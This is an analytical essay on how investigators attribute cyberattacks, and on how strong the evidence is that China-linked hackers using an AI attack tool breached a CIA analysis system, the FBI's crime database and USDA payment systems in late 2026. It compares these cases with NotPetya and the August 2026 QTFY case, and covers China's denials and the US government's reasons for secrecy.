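Investigators can be misled even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In June 2017, a destructive program now known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and displayed a ransom demand. It contained code from Petya, ransomware that criminals had used since 2016, and many early accounts described the attack as another attempt at extortion.

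They exposed the error by looking at what the program did. Ransomware of this kind shows each victim an identification code, which the criminals need to work out that victim's key. Kaspersky's researchers found that NotPetya's codes were random characters with no connection to any key. The attackers could not have restored the files of a victim who paid, so they were probably not after money. In February 2018, the British and US governments blamed the Russian military. In 2020, prosecutors charged the same GRU officers over both NotPetya and the Olympics attack.

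NotPetya also spread using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the NSA had reportedly developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware the following month, and the GRU used it in NotPetya in June. An investigator who assumed that the attacker came from the same country as the tool's developer would have blamed the United States for both attacks.

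Attributing an attack to the NSA because it used EternalBlue would have been risky even before the leak, when the tool was still secret. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had been using versions of other tools from the same NSA collection since March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an attack. Investigators would likewise have to show how the intruders got their copy of ARTEX, even if the intruders used it on the analysis system before its release in July.

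## Evidence beyond the tool and the link to the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches

According to YAC News, the US officials who blamed China-linked hackers cited not only ARTEX but also other forensic details from the break-ins and the choice of targets. They did not disclose the forensic details, so the public cannot judge whether these are strong evidence or add very little. The main publicly known technical evidence came from a private company, SpyCloud, and concerns a server.

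### SpyCloud's research

SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, shared research with the Times on a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. YAC News reports that activity on the server matched working hours in China, and Constantin adds that the company reached its conclusion with high confidence. The timing could justify high confidence that someone was working Chinese hours, but not that they worked for the Chinese state.

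YAC News's summary of the research names no victims and does not connect the server with the analysis system. The server may have been used in all three breaches, or only in the one at the FBI or the one at the Agriculture Department. The hackers only "appeared" to be renting it, so its link to them is also an inference. If they never used it against the analysis system, SpyCloud's findings help identify who breached that system only if one group carried out more than one of the breaches.

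SpyCloud does not seem to have published its research, so other companies can't compare the server's address with their own records. SpyCloud had earlier analysed two leaks that revealed information about China's hacking contractors, one of them involving VenusTech, a major Chinese security vendor. That experience should help the company recognise a Chinese operator, but it might also make it quicker to suspect one.

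### What a server can reveal

Attackers often rent servers instead of using their own. The security company Darktrace found that rented servers are cheap, quick to set up and anonymous, and that their traffic can pass for legitimate activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace reports attackers are hijacking SaaS accounts* (2025). Operators can still reveal who they are through what they leave on the server.

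The most useful traces are records of what the operator did. The security company Group-IB reconstructed the timeline of one intrusion from the attackers' command history. Investigators can also compare such records with the victim's logs. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one AI-driven attack from both sides, because the operator's logs had leaked. If a server's log shows an unusual command sent at 10:14 and the victim's log shows the same command arriving a second later, the attack almost certainly came through that server. A match like this for the analysis system would be far better evidence than working hours.

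A server can also link attacks on different victims. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an exposed server from which one operator ran 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. Investigators who saw only the victims' networks might have attributed the attacks to several groups.

Identifying the operator usually takes more personal evidence, such as an email account or password that the same person has used elsewhere. SpyCloud is well placed to look for such reuse because it collects leaked and stolen data, but there is no public sign that it found any here.

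Location can also help if it is precise enough. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, studied a group it calls RedHotel, which operated in 17 countries between 2021 and 2023. Evidence from the group's servers suggested that its administrators were in Chengdu, a city in south-western China, and its methods resembled those of other contractors linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The city was more informative than a time zone, which covers far more people, because several such contractors work there.

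Such evidence can mislead, because two attacks that come from the same hosting provider may have nothing else in common. iTnews' *Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups* reports that one obscure provider, Cloudzy, had supplied server space to at least 17 state-sponsored hacking groups, according to researchers at the security company Halcyon.

A server with Chinese-language material and AI hacking tools may also belong to criminals. CyberInsider describes a group, UAT-10147, whose servers held two AI security tools, PentestGPT and DeepAudit, and an AI-generated attack guide that included details from a real break-in. Talos linked with medium confidence some of the group's tools for manipulating search results to someone using the Chinese alias "xshen". But it judged with moderate-to-high confidence that the group was after money.

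### How much working hours prove

Working hours help rule out distant countries but are much less useful for choosing between neighbours. The table converts a nine-to-six workday in Beijing into local time elsewhere in November.

| City | Local time during Beijing office hours |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 09:00–18:00 |
| Pyongyang | 10:00–19:00 |
| Phnom Penh | 08:00–17:00 |
| Tehran | 04:30–13:30 |
| Moscow | 04:00–13:00 |
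| Washington | 20:00–05:00 |

These hours fit a working day in China, but also in Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, which are in the same time zone. A hacker in Pyongyang would only have to start an hour later than usual, while one in Moscow would have to start before dawn. The hours would also be plausible for Cambodia, where YAC News reports that one of the criminal groups using ARTEX is based.

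SpyCloud's research adds a limited amount to the evidence from the tool, because the working hours count against Russia and Iran, which the use of ARTEX already makes less likely suspects than North Korea or a criminal gang. With both clues, an analyst can be fairly sure that the hackers were in East or South-East Asia, but can't tell much about which of the remaining suspects was responsible.

A hacker anywhere in the world might also choose to work during Beijing office hours, because they fall at night in Washington, when fewer people are watching US government networks.

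Investigators could test this by checking which days the hackers took off. A hacker avoiding American staff would have good reason to work at weekends, while an office worker in China would tend not to. A week without activity during China's National Day holiday at the start of October would be stronger evidence, because neither North Korea nor Cambodia has the same week off. The test requires several weeks of records, and the public does not know how many SpyCloud has.

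AI agents complicate the method because they can work all night without their operator. The times when a person logged in or typed instructions are therefore more informative than the times of the attacks. Vapor Panda's transcripts marked human instructions separately. SpyCloud would have found it harder to tell the operator's hours from the agents' if it had only had a record of network traffic.

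### The FBI's crime database

CNN first reported on the evening of Friday 20 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its NCIC database. The Associated Press confirmed this the next day through a person familiar with the matter (*FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The FBI declined to comment, but President Trump acknowledged the breach in a Fox News interview.

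Greig (2026) reports in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that sources dated the attack to Thursday 19 November. If that is right, the FBI noticed it within about a day, which would fit a tool as noisy as ARTEX. But Thursday could also be the day the FBI discovered an older break-in.

The database includes records on fugitives, missing people, suspected terrorists and stolen property. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) notes that police routinely check the database during traffic stops to see whether a driver is wanted. A foreign intelligence service might want to know whether American police were looking for one of its agents, and a criminal gang might want to know the same about its members. The choice of target therefore fits several other suspects about as well as it fits China.

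The extent of the intruders' access is also unclear. Sabin notes that a breach of the NCIC doesn't necessarily mean hackers reached or stole the whole database. Police forces across the country use the system, so an intruder might have needed only one officer's stolen login. If so, the break-in required much less skill than one might expect of an FBI breach.

A criminal gang called ShinyHunters had already claimed in September to have taken two terabytes of FBI data, including personal information about thousands of employees and job applicants. Greig reports that police later arrested several people in that investigation. Nobody has publicly connected the gang with the NCIC breach, but the September theft shows that an intruder at the FBI may be a criminal rather than a spy.

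On 21 November, Sabin wrote that it was unclear who was behind the NCIC breach. By 4 December, officials and cybersecurity experts had told the Times that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had "likely" carried it out. They released no log entry, server address or other trace to support either the link to China or the use of ARTEX. The working hours that SpyCloud found may be part of the evidence, if the server had anything to do with the NCIC.

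Pavithran notes that the FBI, in its alert about ARTEX, did not link the tool to any of the government breaches or blame China for them, but the alert came out six days before the reported date of the NCIC attack.

### The Agriculture Department's payment systems

Nextgov/FCW reported the Agriculture Department incident first, on 19 November. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) quotes an internal email saying that the department's cybersecurity centre had "uncovered a security incident". It was not clear who had broken in or whether they had taken any data.

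The next day, ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) cited a source who said that the branch of the department that runs farm programmes had sent out a notice about a security breach on 16 November. The breach affected mapping, payments and contracting systems, which were shut down until further notice. Richard Fordyce, the under secretary in charge of the branch, told reporters that the cause was a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update".

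The disruption is weak evidence of what the attackers wanted. Farmers could not make or receive some payments because staff had taken systems offline, which is a normal way to contain an intruder. Staff could have done the same after discovering a spy who only wanted to copy files quietly.

This is the hardest of the three breaches to explain as deliberate Chinese espionage. Payment and contract records could interest an intelligence service that collects personal data in bulk, but they would also interest an ordinary thief. They are not an obvious target for someone who also wanted the material in the CIA's analysis system. The mixture of victims makes more sense if AI agents were searching the internet for neglected systems and attacking whatever they found. In that case, the officials' argument from the choice of targets would be weak.

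According to Constantin's summary, some officials and experts said that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had probably breached the Agriculture Department. As with the NCIC breach, nobody has published the evidence that the hackers used ARTEX or were linked to China.

### The outages of the same month

The breaches became public during a series of computer failures at government agencies and large companies, which people might assume were also attacks. These included failures at the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The NSA failure affected an internal system that carries classified messages, according to ABC News.

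The Associated Press reported that Trump administration officials attributed these outages to routine work to upgrade systems and fix vulnerabilities. It also found no immediate indication that the NCIC breach was connected to them.

Officials have a reason to play down a successful attack on the NSA, so their statements alone are not conclusive. But Fordyce openly described the Agriculture Department's trouble as a cyberthreat in the same week, so the government was not denying every attack. Without evidence to the contrary, the NSA and FAA outages should not be attributed to ARTEX or to China.

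### One campaign or several

Officials and researchers told the Times that it was unusual for so many break-ins to succeed at once, and officials thought AI had probably made this possible. YAC News describes the pattern as unusual for Chinese operators in particular. If that is right, the number of simultaneous break-ins is slight evidence against a Chinese group, unless AI explains it.

Suppose serious breaches of federal systems become public about once a month on average and are unrelated to each other. The chance of three or more in a given month is then about 8 percent. If a new tool tripled every hacker's rate of breaches, raising the overall average to three a month, that chance would be about 58 percent, even with no connection between the attackers.

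The first of these rates is close to the one in the public record. Greig and the Associated Press together mention six earlier incidents in the ten months before November 2026, two at the FBI and one each at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the federal bankruptcy courts, and the departments of Defense and Transportation. The list is probably incomplete. Several of the incidents had no obvious connection to China, such as the ransomware attack on the firearms bureau.

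The higher rate is plausible too. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, reported on 23 November that successful attacks by AI agents had grown explosively in the previous three weeks. Most of the ARTEX consoles that The Hacker News reported had also appeared since early October. The outages suggest another possible cause of the higher rate. If agencies were hurrying to fix newly found flaws, many systems must have been vulnerable at the same time, and many different groups could have exploited them.

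The run of successes is therefore decent evidence that something had made hacking easier. It is much weaker evidence that one group was responsible, because separate groups using the same public tool would also have produced the same run.

The breaches might not all have involved ARTEX. By late November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet threats, was scanning daily for 15 AI attack programs (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). Investigators who had found ARTEX in one agency's logs might have been too quick to identify it in the next agency's.

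One group could have managed all three break-ins. The operator that VULONE describes reached 48 systems in just over two weeks, and the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. This removes an old objection to the single-campaign theory, that no team would have enough staff. But if ARTEX requires so little skill, three unskilled groups could also have managed one break-in each.

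Even closely similar attacks can be separate. The security company Hunt.io published research in July on a Chinese-speaking operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek to break into systems in four countries. It then found a second campaign that also used commercial AI models, with targets including the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) treats the two as distinct because their servers, tools and targets differed. The public evidence on the three US breaches is thinner, consisting mainly of a shared tool and a suspected country.

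Investigators could connect the breaches with a server address that appears in more than one agency's logs at about the same time, as Microsoft did for the ConnectWise attack. A single ARTEX target list that included all three systems would be stronger evidence. Investigators may already have such evidence among their undisclosed forensic details. SpyCloud's server would be an obvious place to look for it.

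Until someone publishes a link between the three breaches, the theory that they were a single campaign seems about as likely as not. The breaches became known within nine days of each other, and officials suspect the same tool and the same country in each. But the victims have little in common, the tool was free, and other hackers were unusually active that month. The Agriculture Department breach seems the most likely of the three to be separate.

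Whether the same group was responsible affects how much evidence the other two breaches provide about the one at the CIA. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure that China-linked hackers had broken into the NCIC, but saw only a 50 percent chance that the same group had broken into the analysis system. Suppose also that, if the breaches were separate, the analyst would see a 50 percent chance that China was behind the one at the CIA. The overall chance of a China-linked culprit there would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. The officials were less sure about the NCIC than about the analysis system, so the NCIC breach probably explains little of their confidence about the CIA.

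## From anonymous officials to a formal accusation

By 6 December 2026, no US agency had publicly accused China of breaking into the analysis system. Constantin, writing that day, still attributed the claim to officials who had spoken to the New York Times. Those officials had grown more confident since November, but they had not put their own or their agencies' names to the accusation, so nobody would have to retract it if it proved wrong.

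A formal attribution is a public accusation that a government makes in its own name, for example in an indictment, a sanctions notice or a joint advisory. The US government made one in August 2026, when it blamed a private Chinese company's hackers for years of attacks on federal agencies. By then the FBI had been investigating for about seven years.

### What a formal accusation adds

Before a government formally accuses another country, lawyers and several agencies usually approve the wording, so the claim has already withstood some objections. The government also publishes a fixed text, often with some evidence that outsiders can check.

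The standard of proof depends on the form the accusation takes. To get an indictment or a warrant to seize property, US prosecutors need only probable cause, or reasonable grounds for belief. A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but cases against hackers in China seldom reach trial because China does not extradite its citizens. Agencies can publish an advisory without going to court.

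A formal accusation can rest on weaker evidence than an anonymous one. ODNI's guide reserves "high confidence" for belief beyond a reasonable doubt, while an indictment requires only probable cause. An official who has read the hackers' messages may also be more certain than a prosecutor who has only bank records.

No international rule sets how much proof a government needs before it blames another. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that such accusations should be substantiated and that an attack's origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame its government. By that standard, SpyCloud's finding about Chinese working hours could not alone support an accusation against Beijing.

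### The August 2026 case

On 26 August, the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used by a group called QTFY. They said the group was state-sponsored and worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. It ran QScan, which searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and tried to break in, and QTRouter, which hid where attacks came from by passing them through other people's devices, such as home routers and cameras.

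The evidence came out in a sworn FBI affidavit, which a court in California unsealed, and a joint advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), a US military unit, issued the advisory together. The NSA (2026) also issued its own press release.

According to the Bureau's account of the affidavit, hackers tried twice in August 2019 to exploit a flaw in equipment protecting a NASA server, but failed because NASA had already fixed it. Investigators traced the attacking address to an account registered to a man in Changsha, in southern China, and to two Gmail addresses. Search warrants on Google then turned up five connected accounts. Shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that one person was using several of them.

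Investigators connected the group to successful break-ins through another internet address. In September 2024, hackers used a previously unknown flaw to enter three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and two other organisations. Investigators traced the access to a single address, and a month later one of the domains the government has now seized pointed to it.

The payment records were harder to dismiss. Someone registered one domain for $85.70 through PayPal, using a Chinese bank card and an internet address in Jiangsu, the province that includes Nanjing. The payment for another domain came through an internet address in Taiwan, which on its own might have led an investigator to look for the buyer there, but the records tied the payment to a Chinese name, phone number and bank card.

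This is much closer to the method in ODNI's guide than anything published about the analysis system. The hosting, email and payment records came from different companies, so one mistake was unlikely to spoil all of them. About 20 of the advisory's 36 pages list internet addresses and domains, most with the dates investigators first and last saw them. Other companies can compare these with their own records. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, who had tracked the activity for more than 18 months. Lumen helped with the disruption, so its check was not fully independent, but it could observe the network itself.

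Publishing evidence also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Several addresses in the advisory have a "last seen" date years before their "first seen" date, and one server's address differs between the text and the table. These look like clerical errors and do little to weaken the case. Nobody outside the investigation can check the evidence about the analysis system for similar errors.

The Justice Department was also imprecise about which institutions had been breached. Its release lists NASA and the Senate among the "victims" of QTFY's intrusions, but the advisory's timeline records the March 2026 attempt on the Senate as unsuccessful, and the attempts on NASA that The Bureau describes also failed. The Hacker News quotes the same sentence with "targets" in place of "victims", so the department may have changed the wording. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026)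 reported that the hackers had gained access to both NASA and the Senate. Kapko's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (2026) noted that the Senate attempt had failed.

The legal ground for seizing the domains was money laundering, because someone had sent money from China to the United States to support hacking. The court had to consider whether the government could take the domains. It held no trial on whether Chinese intelligence had ordered the break-ins, so its involvement does not establish that claim. The accounts of the case mention no criminal charges that would lead to such a trial.

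### The company's ties to Chinese intelligence

CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that the company received payments from the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. The FBI took these payments, its main evidence of a state connection, as a sign that the company had hacked "on behalf of" China.

The advisory adds that the company did business with two MSS units, which it identifies by number. It says some of the company's hackers had served in the Chinese army and used their connections to win contracts. It also reports that Chinese government personnel in four places used QTRouter themselves. Investigators inferred this from internet addresses in China and distinctive labels in the users' traffic. The advisory does not explain how they told government users from the company's own staff.

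This is strong evidence that the company worked for the Chinese state, but weaker evidence that the state ordered any particular break-in. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reports that the company's main customers were the MSS and the army, but that it also had unspecified customers outside the government. The advisory describes the company's hackers buying and selling access to victims' networks on a freelance market. The company might therefore have carried out some break-ins because a customer ordered them, and others in the hope of selling the access. No published account links an MSS payment to the hacking of a particular victim.

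Kapko calls the company a government-funded "front company", which suggests that the state set it up as a disguise. The advisory calls it an "enabling company", a looser term that fits a real business with several clients.

One of the two MSS units had also worked with a firm associated with Salt Typhoon, so one intelligence office can use more than one contractor. Even if investigators learned which office wanted the CIA's data, they would still have to find out who stole it. According to the advisory, QTFY had spent two years working AI into its methods. But nobody has publicly connected the group with ARTEX or the analysis system.

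### Officers, contractors, sellers and criminals

In the simplest kind of state hacking, serving officers do the hacking themselves. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese army with hacking American companies. Officers can also direct someone else. CISA (2021) described an employee of the company Hainan Xiandun who carried out orders from three named MSS officers. Officials have a much better case against the state if they can name the officers and show the orders than if they can show only that a company has government clients.

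Contractors have more independence. According to the Justice Department's indictment in the case of i-Soon, another Chinese company, the firm worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. An attack "for the Chinese state" might therefore be a job for one provincial office, done without the knowledge of leaders in Beijing.

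Some hackers steal data before they have a buyer. The FBI has described a hacker named Yin, who hoped to buy a car with the money from selling stolen US data. At least once, he passed stolen data to a man named Zhou, who worked with an i-Soon employee to sell it. Security companies track the pair's activities under names such as APT27 and Silk Typhoon. Investigators might correctly identify such a group from technical evidence on a victim's network without learning that its members were working for themselves.

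A criminal might operate from China, as the possible suspect in the South Korean bank thefts may do, without having any government customer.

| Hacker's relationship with the state | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| officer, or someone following an officer's orders | Hainan Xiandun employee | messages or orders from the officer |
| contractor | i-Soon, Nanjing Xinjiuwei | a contract or payment for a particular target |
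| freelance thief who sells to the state | Yin and Zhou | an offer or sale made after the theft |
| criminal with no state customer | possible suspect in the South Korean thefts | sales to other criminals, or extortion |

These differences affect who is to blame. Under the usual reading of international law, a private hacker's attack counts as an act of the state if the hacker followed the state's instructions or worked under its direction or control. Buying the stolen files afterwards would probably not make the state responsible for the attack, although the intelligence loss to the United States would be the same.

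Payment dates could help show whether a contractor or a freelancer broke into the analysis system. An MSS payment before the break-in would suggest a commission, while one soon afterwards would fit a freelancer's sale, though contractors also get paid on delivery. No payment records for this breach are public, so "China-linked" could describe any row of the table.

However, the phrase does not always mean that officials doubt the state's involvement. The joint advisory calls QTFY a "China-linked hacking group" in its title, and the Justice Department called it "state-sponsored" on the same day. The officials who spoke to the Times may have had similar evidence of state involvement and chosen the same cautious words.

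### Beijing's reply

China rejected the August accusation the next day. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian as saying that China opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law. Lin said the US statement "lacks factual evidence" and accused Washington of spreading disinformation for political purposes. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) also reports the ministry's warning against "smearing" China.

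Lin then called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire". The ministry's example was an alleged NSA attack on China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Lin complained that Washington had not responded to such cases. Even if true, the allegation would not show who broke into American networks, though it would weaken any American claim that only China behaves this way.

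IANS reported that the Chinese embassy's reply to the December report also accused Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China. The embassy had given a more precise denial in December 2025, when Vicens, reporting for Reuters, quoted spokesperson Liu Pengyu as saying that the government does not "encourage, support or connive at cyber attacks". This denial of state involvement leaves open the possibility that private hackers in China carried out an attack without the government's help or knowledge.

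Lin's complaint about evidence was wrong in August. The US government had published technical traces, and its affidavit described a trail of accounts and payments. Beijing could fairly have argued that the public evidence of who had ordered the break-ins was weaker, but Lin did not make that distinction in the published remarks.

The same complaint is much stronger in the case of the analysis system. No agency has itself made the accusation, and the US government has published no server address, log entry or payment record from that breach, so neither China nor anyone else can rebut the evidence.

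### Reasons for keeping the evidence secret

The officials quoted about the breach have not explained why they are withholding the evidence. The Times's sources asked for anonymity in November because the matter was sensitive and not yet public, according to The Straits Times. That explains their anonymity, but not why the government has since published no traces of the breach.

US agencies have good reasons for secrecy in cases like this. If they are reading the hackers' messages, even a short quotation could show the hackers which account to abandon. If investigators are watching a rented server, publishing its address would probably lead the hackers to stop using it. An informant who is identified could be imprisoned or killed.

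The August case shows that these reasons can weaken with time. The FBI released its evidence when it seized the domains, and the hackers were going to notice the seizure anyway. It could also describe search warrants and bank payments without revealing any informant or intercepted message it might have had. The joint advisory attributes its information only to "incident response and investigative techniques", so the agencies may have kept their most sensitive sources out of it.

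The need for secrecy is a less convincing reason to withhold everything about the analysis system, because the agencies could publish some traces of ARTEX without revealing their evidence about China. They might still hesitate if the logs would show how the network worked or what its defenders had missed.

US agencies have supported earlier accusations against Chinese hackers in detail, so a reader can reasonably give officials some credit for what they may know. But a claim that the evidence is secret should not by itself make anyone think China is more likely to be responsible.

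### The political setting

Shortly before a November summit in China with Xi Jinping, President Trump told Fox News that the United States and China spy on each other and that he thought the Americans were better at it. Infobae's translation of the December Times article includes the remark. The remark came before the press reported the breach of the analysis system, so it was not a response to the breach and is not evidence of who carried it out. But it makes it harder for Washington to argue that no government should spy on the CIA.

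Trump was less relaxed about the break-in at the FBI's crime database, telling Fox News on 21 November that it was "not good", according to The Straits Times. He did not name a culprit in the quoted remark.

The next day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and acting cyber director, tried to calm the public. He told ABC that cyber incidents had long been part of American life and that the FBI was dealing with its breach "in the ordinary course". He said this two days before the Times reported the breach at the CIA and at ODNI, his own office. It is not publicly known whether he already knew of that breach. His statement doesn't indicate who was responsible, since officials might offer the same reassurance about a spy or a thief.

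A government may name a culprit to warn other possible victims, justify sanctions or a seizure, or persuade allies to act with it. It may also hope to deter the next attack, though deterrence has a poor record. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes how, in 2023, the US government shut down one network of hijacked devices used by Chinese hackers, but a sister network then more than doubled in size.

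A government can have equally good reasons not to accuse another state publicly. Investigators may not have enough evidence, or they may want to keep watching the hackers. Officials may fear retaliation, want to avoid drawing attention to their own poor defences, or regard the theft of government secrets as ordinary spying. After hackers stole millions of personnel records from the US government in 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect", but the Obama administration chose not to accuse China formally.

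There is no public evidence that Trump's summit with Xi explains the lack of a formal accusation. The August case counts slightly against that explanation, because the Justice Department accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers the month before Xi was due to visit the United States. CTV News reports that when a Fox News interviewer asked whether Trump would raise the hacking with Xi, Attorney General Todd Blanche would not say, but insisted that it "has to stop".

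The silence had also lasted only 12 days by 6 December, counting from the first Times report on the analysis system. By comparison, the US government took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. In one of the faster cases, the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures a little over three weeks after the attack became known.

Suppose Washington formally accuses China within 12 days in 5 percent of the cases where China-linked hackers are responsible, and never accuses China when they are not. An analyst who began with a 70 percent chance that China-linked hackers were responsible should then lower it to about 69 percent after 12 days of silence. A year without an accusation would be stronger evidence against their involvement, but the 2015 case suggests that officials could privately blame China even during a long silence.
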